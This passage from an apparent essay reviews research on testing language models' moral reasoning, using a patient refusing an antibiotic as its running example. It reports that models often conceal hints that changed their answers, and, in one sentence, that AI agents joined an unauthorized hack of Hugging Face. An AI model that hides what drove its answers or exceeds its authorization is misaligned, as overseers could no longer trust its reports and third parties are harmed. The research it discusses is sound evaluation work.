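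The test needs to change both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details, because a system that always prints "accept" would correctly ignore an irrelevant detail such as the window, and a system that changes its verdict whenever the text changes would react to a relevant one such as the confusion over the drugs. The tester must also decide in advance which details are morally relevant.

| Change to the woman's case | Does it matter morally? | What the verdict should do |
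|---|---|---|
| She has confused the antibiotic with another drug | Yes | Move towards trying again |
| She is refusing only because her son told her to | Yes | Move towards trying again |
| Her bed is by the window | No | Stay the same |
| The carer mentions that the ward smells of drains | No | Stay the same |
| She will probably die without the antibiotic | Disputed | Disputed |

The last change makes no difference under MedEthEx's principle, because the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. Many people would still want the carer to check with her once more. The test will therefore partly measure whether the model agrees with the tester, whichever answer the tester marks as correct.

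Few researchers have tested models in this way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 23 examined whether a model could weigh the relevant features of a case, some of them indirectly, and three examined whether it could tell when it needed more information. By their count, just one paper required the model to find the relevant details in raw information.

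### Picking out what matters

Whoever writes a test case has usually already picked out the morally relevant facts. "A competent patient who knows the risk refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds" states them outright, so the model doesn't have to find them. On a real chart, the important line might be "says the pink ones made her ill last year", somewhere between the patient's lunch order and her daughter's phone number.

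Kilov and colleagues gave six models and a group of ordinary people five tasks for each case:

1. Identify the morally relevant features.
2. Say how much each one matters.
3. Explain why it matters.
4. Reach an overall judgement.
5. Say what further information would help.

The first experiment used twelve cases from earlier papers. 590 people compared pairs of answers and judged which was better at each task. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and four did significantly better at identifying the relevant features. The second experiment used twelve new cases that avoided morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from people in explaining reasons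 or reaching a judgement.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a clear but moderate drop on the first task, the largest of the models tested. Its score was 0.14 above that of the human answers in the first experiment and 0.35 below it in the second. By the formula that relates preferences to scores, annotators would prefer its answer to the human one about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second.

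Irrelevant detail may not explain the whole result. The new cases also differed from the old ones in their wording, and they could not have been in the models' training data. Isolating the effect of the detail would require testing the same case with and without it. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each case but took each model's first answer. The raters judged professional philosophers' answers no better than other people's, so either the answers weren't better or the raters couldn't tell. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

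Even so, the experiments identify a failure that rating the final paragraph would not reveal. A model can match people at explaining the considerations it picks out and still miss the right one. For example, it could write an excellent paragraph about autonomy after overlooking the line about the pink tablets.

### Bad smells and close relatives

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, compared the same cases with and without irrelevant detail. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short stories and half pictures. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed each story before a choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and linked the two with the word "Later".

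Compared with no story, an unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on average over 30 per cent less likely to choose the moral action, even in clear cases. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10 per cent, so much of the effect on Llama came from putting any story in front of the case. Unpleasant stories also made GPT-4.1, the one large model in the study, less likely to choose the moral action in clear cases, but the stories made no significant difference to how it judged other people's conduct. The pictures had much weaker effects.

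Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it. Telling them to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and made some of them worse. One chain of thought suggests why a model might be hard to correct. After reading about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, Qwen3 4B, another small model, reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and decide accordingly. It seems to have been predicting what someone in that situation would do, which a bad mood could affect, when it was supposed to choose an action.

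Irrelevant details sway people too: in older experiments that Shaw and colleagues cite, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Being swayed by a smell therefore doesn't show that a model has no moral understanding, unless it shows the same about the people in those experiments. It is a reason to doubt a particular verdict, and to keep irrelevant details, such as complaints about the drains, out of the description of a patient.

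Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested the effect of details that arguably ought to matter. In one of their 302 dilemmas, a criminal gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They changed such cases by spelling out the good that breaking a moral rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the chooser's family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

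In a smaller survey, the verdicts of 132 people also shifted, by about 12 points for family, 10 or 11 for suffering and 8 for consequences. Most models responded most strongly to consequences. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did when the details changed, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were responding to the same considerations.

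These shifts are harder to interpret than the effect of a foul smell. Sauter and Schirmer kept the outcomes of each action the same, so a careful reader already knew that killing the leader would save lives. Someone who had weighed that properly at first might not shift when reminded of it. Replacing strangers with relatives changes the facts, but people disagree about whether it should change the verdict. Most of us would let a man rescue his own daughter first, but a carer who accepts strangers' refusals would be wrong to bully her own mother when she refuses.

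### The same case in other words

A stricter test changes only the wording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* put nine models in charge of simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant that might be leaking. The researchers described each of three situations in five ways, keeping the morally relevant facts the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one situation.

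The same models usually responded sensibly to the stakes. In one situation, a confused elderly customer had already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and situation showed much wavering as the stakes rose. So a model's verdict can depend both on a relevant consideration and on how someone happened to phrase the case.

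The researchers conclude that such systems are not yet the kind of thing that developers can meaningfully align with human values. Three situations are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the orderly response to stakes counts against it. The researchers offer two explanations for the instability. Either the model has a consistent policy that the wording obscures, or it has no policy beyond its shifting verdicts. As with the system that goes wrong only after a long discharge summary, repeating the test can't show which explanation is right, and we would have to look at the mechanism to find out.

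A model can also score well by being rigid. The researchers measured whether verdicts were stable across wordings, moved steadily with the stakes and stayed away from fifty-fifty. A program that always printed "accept" would get a perfect score on all three measures and fail only the fourth condition, which uses cases where everyone involved prefers one option and whoever is in charge permits it. On the ward, such a case could involve a patient who says no but asks the carer to come back after lunch and explain the drug again. The researchers recognize the danger and don't recommend training models to maximize the score.

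### What belongs on the list

One can also check which considerations a model mentions. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote scoring rubrics. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018, and each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. For the woman who refuses the antibiotic, an answer might get +3 for considering whether she understands the risk and −3 for recommending that the carer hide the tablet in her food. A language model checks answers against the criteria. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, the two sides scored about the same, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one verdict. The researchers concluded that even leading models were lacking in moral reasoning.

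Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar dispute that conclusion in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Lazar also co-wrote the survey and the study by Kilov and colleagues, which are less optimistic). They argue that an open-ended answer needn't mention everything its writer has thought of. A nurse who gives her advice in three sentences may have considered ten things. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' own task of writing a rubric, and measured how much of the experts' content it captured in 100 of the dilemmas. Here are the three leading models they tested, with two of the four small ones:

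| Model | Captured in its open answer (%) | Captured in its rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. They are right that the open answers understate what the models can come up with. But the table could also mean that the rubric task is too easy. Llama 3.1 8B's rubric captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its open answers were 18 points behind. Lines such as "considers the patient's autonomy" and "considers the effect on her family" would suit almost any hospital case, and a long list of them will match many of an expert's criteria. One could check this by comparing each model's rubric with an expert's rubric for a different dilemma. If the model's rubric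 still captured 60 or 70 per cent of the expert's criteria, most of the credit would be for stock phrases.

Llama 3.2 3B also became over 30 per cent less likely to choose the moral action after an unpleasant story. Evidently, it can produce a good list of moral considerations without reliably basing its decisions on them.

Zhu and Lazar also think that the experts' criteria were often too specific. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites for criteria that broke this rule, and after a second model reviewed the proposals, 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria had changed. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of that increase is fair, since many criteria had bundled several demands together. But a general criterion is easier to meet without attending to the case. "Considers whether she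 has confused the antibiotic with the drug that made her sick" might become "considers whether she understands the treatment", which any stock paragraph on consent would satisfy. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, about one point behind Claude Opus 4.6.

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that the original benchmark may reward a model for listing considerations it never uses, and penalize one that reasons well without spelling everything out. For example, Julie, the nurse who always does the right thing but can't explain it, would score badly.

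They mainly object that researchers often use tests of moral *values* as tests of moral *norms*. Many such tests rely on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model's answers can rate harm as very important without specifying what anyone should do about it. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to treat a person merely as a means, however much harm doing so would prevent. Two carers may be equally worried about the woman's complications, yet one will press her while the other accepts her decision.

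Kierans and colleagues would have a model produce a verdict together with a justification that follows from a theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. This would be much better than a questionnaire. It wouldn't establish understanding, though, because the rulebook program could pass just by deriving its verdicts from principles. McDowell would add that a good nurse often has no principle from which her verdict follows.

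Another skill is judging whether someone else's argument works. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests how well models judge critiques of philosophical positions. One such position is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is". The argument starts from what someone believes, including a moral claim, adds that these beliefs are true, and concludes that the moral claim holds. A good critic grants that the argument is valid but objects that its premises already contain an "ought". The resulting ranking of models matches people's general sense of which models are better. A model with this skill could identify a bad argument for pressing the woman, but it might still reach its own verdict about her without using the skill.

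### Three wrongs in a circle

If a model weighs moral considerations, it should treat some wrongs as worse than others. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices fit any ranking at all, whatever the ranking was. Suppose a tester asks about three things that a carer might do:

- P: leave a patient in pain
- L: lock a patient in her room
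- F: let a friend jump the queue

In the model's answers, P is worse than L, L is worse than F, and F is worse than P. If each wrong had a score for how bad it was, P's score would have to be both higher and lower than F's. So no ranking fits these answers, however well the model explains each one. A set of choices that avoids such circles is *transitive*.

Because a model's answers are probabilistic, the researchers used three versions of the test. Choices fit a *weak* ordering if the model picks the worse-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. They fit a *decisive* ordering if it does so at least 90 per cent of the time. They fit a *mixture* if the model could be drawing a ranking at random from a fixed collection for each choice.

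A mixture also limits the probabilities. Say that a share *a* of the rankings put P above L, and a share *b* put L above F. At least *a* + *b* − 1 of them must do both, and each of those puts P above F. The probability of choosing P over F therefore can't be lower than *a* + *b* − 1. Here are four invented sets of choices:

| P over L | L over F | P over F | Weak ordering? | Decisive ordering? | Mixture? |
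|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | No | No | No |

The third set forms a cycle, because the model favours P over L, L over F, and F over P. Yet a mixture of ten consistent rankings could produce this cycle: four of P, L, F; two of L, F, P; two of F, P, L; and two of F, L, P. Such a mixture needn't be a fault in a model that serves people with different moral views.

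The real test used all 21 pairs of seven values. Wasson and colleagues presented the pairs to five models at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. Of these, 36 fitted a weak ordering, 8 a decisive ordering and 13 a mixture. GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight decisive orderings.

The models' choices clearly have structure. If a coin had settled each of the 21 pairs, only about one set of choices in 400 would have fitted a weak ordering. But much of this structure may have little to do with morality. When the researchers swapped the two situations in each pair, the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, physical harm moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. If the pairs listed the values in a fixed sequence, a system that always chose the situation listed first could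 even produce a perfect ranking, and the exact opposite ranking after the swap.

Averaging each model's choices over all twelve of its sets hid this instability. In the averages, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two values at the top and bottom. But the averaged rankings didn't match the individual sets of choices. A hospital that saw only the averages would think the model had firm priorities, even though its answer about a particular patient might depend on which option the carer mentioned first.

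The test has limits. The researchers had to switch off reasoning to read the probabilities from the first token, so they measured something like a snap judgement. Models that can think before they answer might be more consistent. People's moral judgements also change with the order of the options. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, deny that "worse than" has to be transitive, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. If they are right, a careful deliberator could judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

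Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent ranking would not prove that a model understood anything. A program that ranked the seven values alphabetically would pass all three versions of the test, regardless of the order of the pairs.

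## Testing whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

When a language model advises a carer to accept the woman's refusal, it usually gives a reason, such as that she is competent and knows the risk. The explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the answer. A good explanation can be unfaithful, since the model could give the same reason even if it had answered "accept" only because the carer mentioned that option first.

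The chain of thought looks more promising, because the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) analysed such reasoning on a large scale in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* But we can learn how models decide from their written reasons only if those reasons are faithful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the case that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the model answers "accept". The tester adds the line "A leading consultant thinks the carer should try again" and runs the case again. Now the model answers "try again" and explains that the antibiotic would prevent complications. But the complications were also in the original case, where the model answered "accept". The explanation leaves out the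 consultant's opinion, which is what changed the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on two models that write a long chain of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to twelve models whose weights are public. He added hints that pointed to a wrong answer to 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs with a written hint.

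A judge model then decided whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint. Young also tried a method that searched the chains for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge model (%) | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
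| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five hints | 69.7 | 82.6 |

No single percentage measures how faithful a model is. When scored by the judge model, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's size made little difference. The two methods' results differ most for the professor, perhaps because a word search counts any mention of him, while the judge model assessed whether the reasoning depended on him. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, which Young attributes partly to his more explicit hints. Some of the switches may also have been accidents, since adding almost any text to a question can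 change a model's answer.

A carer usually reads the final answer rather than the chain of thought. About 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, by a rough keyword count, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and then suppress it. That may be too strong, because a model that has to select one of four options doesn't need to explain its choice. Either way, the carer would not learn about the consultant.

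Unlike many moral questions, Young's questions each have one correct answer. A consultant's opinion about the woman may be some evidence about what the carer should do, so taking it into account needn't be a mistake. The remark might also have led the model to reassess the complications and give them more weight, as it might lead a nurse to do. The explanation would then be incomplete, but the stated reason would be real.

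An explanation can also fail by citing a reason that didn't affect the answer. Giving the model a hint won't reveal this, because it could mention the consultant and then add a sentence about autonomy that had no effect. To detect such reasons, a tester has to alter the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut Claude's chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. They found that the answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others. On the ward, a tester could change "she knows the risk" in the model's chain to "she has confused two drugs" and let the model finish. If it still answered "accept", the original sentence probably contributed little.

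### High-minded reasons

One can also compare the reasons a model gives with what it chooses, without planting anything. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford for his dying wife, and graded the reasons they gave. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, to social expectations and rules at Stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles at Stages 5 and 6. For example, a nurse might leave the woman alone because she would otherwise get into trouble, because the hospital has a policy, or because every person has a right to decide what happens to her body.

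Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. They asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, and to answer as a moral philosopher would, and collected three responses to each prompt. Language models graded the responses, placing 86 per cent at Stages 5 or 6 and only 10 per cent at Stage 4, where Kasat and colleagues put about half of human adults. Even the smallest model averaged 5.17.

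The researchers call this *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that models have acquired the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning through training, without the development that normally leads to it. They present this as a hypothesis that their evidence cannot prove. They also compared the stage of each justification with the action the model chose. The two generally corresponded, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers thought better suited to Stage 3 or 4. They call this mismatch *moral decoupling*.

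If a model's reasons supported a different action from the one it chose, that would be good evidence that the reasons hadn't produced the choice. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. Heinz could steal the drug because he fears his wife's family, or refuse to steal it on principle. One of the paper's comparisons relies on the assumption that principled reasoning should lead to breaking rules. By that standard, a model that tells a doctor not to lie because patients have a right to the truth would look decoupled, even though its reason supports its choice.

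Kasat and colleagues also argue that a system whose responses stay at the same stage across six different dilemmas isn't reasoning about the dilemmas. But in their own results, the models' choices varied. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the dilemmas about a trolley, stolen food and a promise, and followed it in the one about a doctor. Only the stage of their justifications stayed the same, and a moral philosopher's justifications would probably also score high on all six.

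The scale fits models badly. A child who moves from "I'll be punished" to "it would be unfair" has given a reason she couldn't have given before, so the change is evidence about how she reasons. A language model learns from text that reflects every stage at once, so there is no reason to expect it to climb the stages in order, and its failure to do so doesn't show what it understands now. Kasat and colleagues admit that their argument may be circular, because the highest stages resemble what the training rewards. That resemblance also makes a high grade poor evidence that a model understands.

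They make a better proposal for future tests, which is to use dilemmas where the most principled-sounding answer is wrong. The patient who has confused her drugs is a good example, because a speech about her autonomy sounds nobler than asking which tablets made her sick.

Statements of doubt can mislead in a similar way. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) reports that chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same choice in almost every trial. David Kidd, who discusses the research there, points out that users who read such a rating may trust the chatbot to deliberate carefully. Someone can find a choice difficult and still make it the same way every time. A nurse, for example, may find every informed refusal hard to accept but accept them all. Still, the rating would be better evidence of deliberation if it rose when the considerations were more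 evenly balanced.

### People invent reasons too

A defender of the models can reply that people also give reasons that didn't produce their verdicts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt described *moral dumbfounding*, in which "judgments are clear but reasons are not" (quoted in Bonnay and Enguehard 2024). In one of his stories, which Bonnay and Enguehard put to ChatGPT, a woman cuts up her old American flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people say this was wrong because a child might have birth defects. When the interviewer reminds them about the contraception, they look for another reason, and some end up saying they can't explain it but know it's wrong.

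Since the verdict remains when the reason is gone, the reason can't have been its only support. Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) used a trick questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the moral opinions people had just marked. People missed most of the reversals. They often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier, so those arguments can't have produced their original answers.

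*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless but taboo acts like those Haidt used. The models condemned these acts slightly less than people do. As with people, the models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful it seemed. This doesn't show that anything bothers the models, because the bother ratings are also just answers, and the models could have learned from human writing which acts people rate as both bothersome and wrong.

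The researchers then asked GPT-5 to help with such acts. It consistently condemned them but often helped anyway. It always refused in a comparison case where the user had openly malicious aims. The researchers see this as a gap between moral judgement and action. But a librarian may think that eating one's dead dog is wrong and still find a reader the recipe, because the act hurts nobody and the decision is the reader's. The gap is more worrying when others may be harmed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that AI agents recognized that hacking the AI company Hugging Face was unauthorized and unethical but took part anyway.

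A single unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a model lacks moral understanding, because by that standard hardly any person would have it either. But this comparison with people doesn't show that models do understand. When a nurse presses a patient to reconsider a refusal because she is irritated, she may later say that she was worried about complications. We credit her with understanding why refusals matter because of what she does on other days, and her explanation is no evidence of it.

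People may also be more consistent than the examples suggest. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues compared what GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated as important in general with how they judged particular wrongs. Someone who says that fairness matters greatly but sees nothing wrong with copying in an exam would fail this test. Most people's judgements fit the values they say they hold, but the two models, both now old, contradicted theirs. So people who can't explain one verdict may still have values that guide most of their others, and we have to test whether a given model does too.

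### Reading and changing what is inside

Researchers can also inspect and alter the process that led to a model's answer, which they cannot do with a nurse. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the text has some feature, such as being about harm.

Suppose each text produces only two activations, which average (4, 1) for texts about harm and (1, 5) for other texts. The difference between the averages is (3, −4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a *direction* for harm, (0.6, −0.8). To score a text, the probe multiplies its first activation by 0.6 and its second by −0.8, then adds the results. The average for harm scores 1.6 and the average for other texts scores −3.4. A new text with activations (3, 2) scores 0.2, which is closer to 1.6, so the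 probe classifies it as about harm.

That shows only that the information is there. The network might never use it, just as a nurse's handwriting might reveal her age without affecting her decisions. To test whether it affects the output, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations. They might add five times the harm direction to the new text's activations, changing them from (3, 2) to (6, −2) and the score from 0.2 to 5.2, then let the network continue. If its answer changes in the expected way, the direction can influence what the model writes. They can also remove a direction and see whether a verdict weakens.

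In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on three small models that had learned only to predict text. The average similarity between the probes' directions was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This partial overlap suggests that the models neither merely detected that a text was about morality, which would have given all six probes the same direction, nor stored the categories as six unrelated topics.

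Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern "integration" and describes it as a precondition for moral reasoning. It may be one, but the pattern alone doesn't establish moral reasoning, since a good thesaurus also lists cruelty and unfairness separately while classing both as wrongs.

He also trained probes on dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. The direction for a conflict between care and authority lay partly in the plane formed by the separate directions for care and authority, but most of it was specific to the conflict. He concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". It's plausible that the model represents the tension, but the probes can't show whether it had already reached a judgment about what the nurse should do, because they learned to distinguish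 dilemmas from neutral sentences.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, added interventions. They computed directions for five foundations in 14 larger models, using differences between averages as in the example above, then checked the directions on Reddit posts labelled by people. In all seven models trained only to predict text, the posts' scores reflected the labels better than chance for every foundation, though sometimes only slightly. Further training strengthened some of these differences and weakened others, but did not create them.

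Yu and colleagues shifted a model's answers to a questionnaire about moral values by adding a direction to its activations. Adding more of the care direction made the model endorse care more strongly, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers changed almost linearly with the strength of the intervention. The researchers got similar control using smaller components, called *features*, some of which seemed to respond separately to physical suffering and emotional distress.

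These experiments show that the directions do more than reflect a text's topic, but not that the directions are specifically moral. The same interventions also shifted the models' answers about political ideology. Endorsing care more strongly also doesn't settle whether to press the woman.

### Harm as a cause and harm as a reason

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give a direct reason for caution about components that affect moral verdicts in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They asked 14 models to complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". In each model, they found ten *attention heads*, parts of the network that bring in information from earlier words, that strongly affected whether the model preferred a word like "justified" or "wrong". They then compared moral cases with cases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence,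 using 227 pairs of phrases that human annotators had checked.

The same attention heads contributed about the same share of the models' preference whether the case was a theft, a rude remark or an ugly mural. Removing these heads weakened the preferences by a fifth to a quarter, for the moral standard and the others alike. Many of the features that had seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally". If Liga and colleagues had tested only moral phrases, they might have concluded that they had found the models' moral reasoning.

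This shows that a component can change a moral verdict without being a moral reason, but not that the models can't tell morality from manners. When asked which standard a case fell under, they picked the annotators' standard for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. In seven of the eight models where the researchers interfered with information about the standard, moral verdicts weakened by 2 to 11 per cent. People may also use one general capacity to judge both thefts and rude remarks, though moral psychologists disagree about this.

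Even a component that specifically represents harm may not make the model treat harm as a reason. Suppose a nurse thinks about the woman's complications and gets so flustered that she clicks the wrong button and orders the antibiotic. Her thought about harm caused the order, but the harm wasn't her reason for it. Likewise, a model's representation of harm might raise the score for "try again" whenever the text mentions complications, whatever else is true of the patient.

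If harm is a reason, its effect should depend on the rest of the case. Someone who agrees with the ethicists will think that the risk of complications supports going back to the patient who has confused her drugs, but gives the carer little or no reason to press the woman who understands her situation. A tester could strengthen the model's representation of harm in both cases and record how much the probability of "try again" rises. Here are two invented results:

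| How harm affects the verdict | Woman who understands | Patient who has confused her drugs |
|---|---|---|
| As a mere trigger | +30 points | +30 points |
| More like a reason | +2 points | +30 points |

The tester could then add that the laboratory had mixed up two samples and that neither patient is ill. Anyone who had treated the complications as a reason for going back would now drop that reason. A state that responds only to the word "complications" would still make "try again" more likely.

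The same method could test the model's explanations of its own verdicts. Suppose it writes that the carer should accept the woman's refusal "because she knows the risk". The tester removes whatever distinguishes patients who understand from patients who don't, and runs the case again. If the model still answers "accept" and gives the same reason, that reason probably didn't produce the verdict. If the verdict changes for the woman but not for patients whose understanding was never relevant, the explanation is much more likely to be faithful.

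This test would be hard to do well. Whether a patient understands her situation can depend on a whole conversation, so a probe for it could easily learn to detect phrases such as "knows the risk" instead. A strong intervention can also push a network into a state that no real text would produce, and its answer may then be weak evidence of how it normally decides. The test also requires access to the model's activations, which a hospital using a commercial model usually doesn't have.
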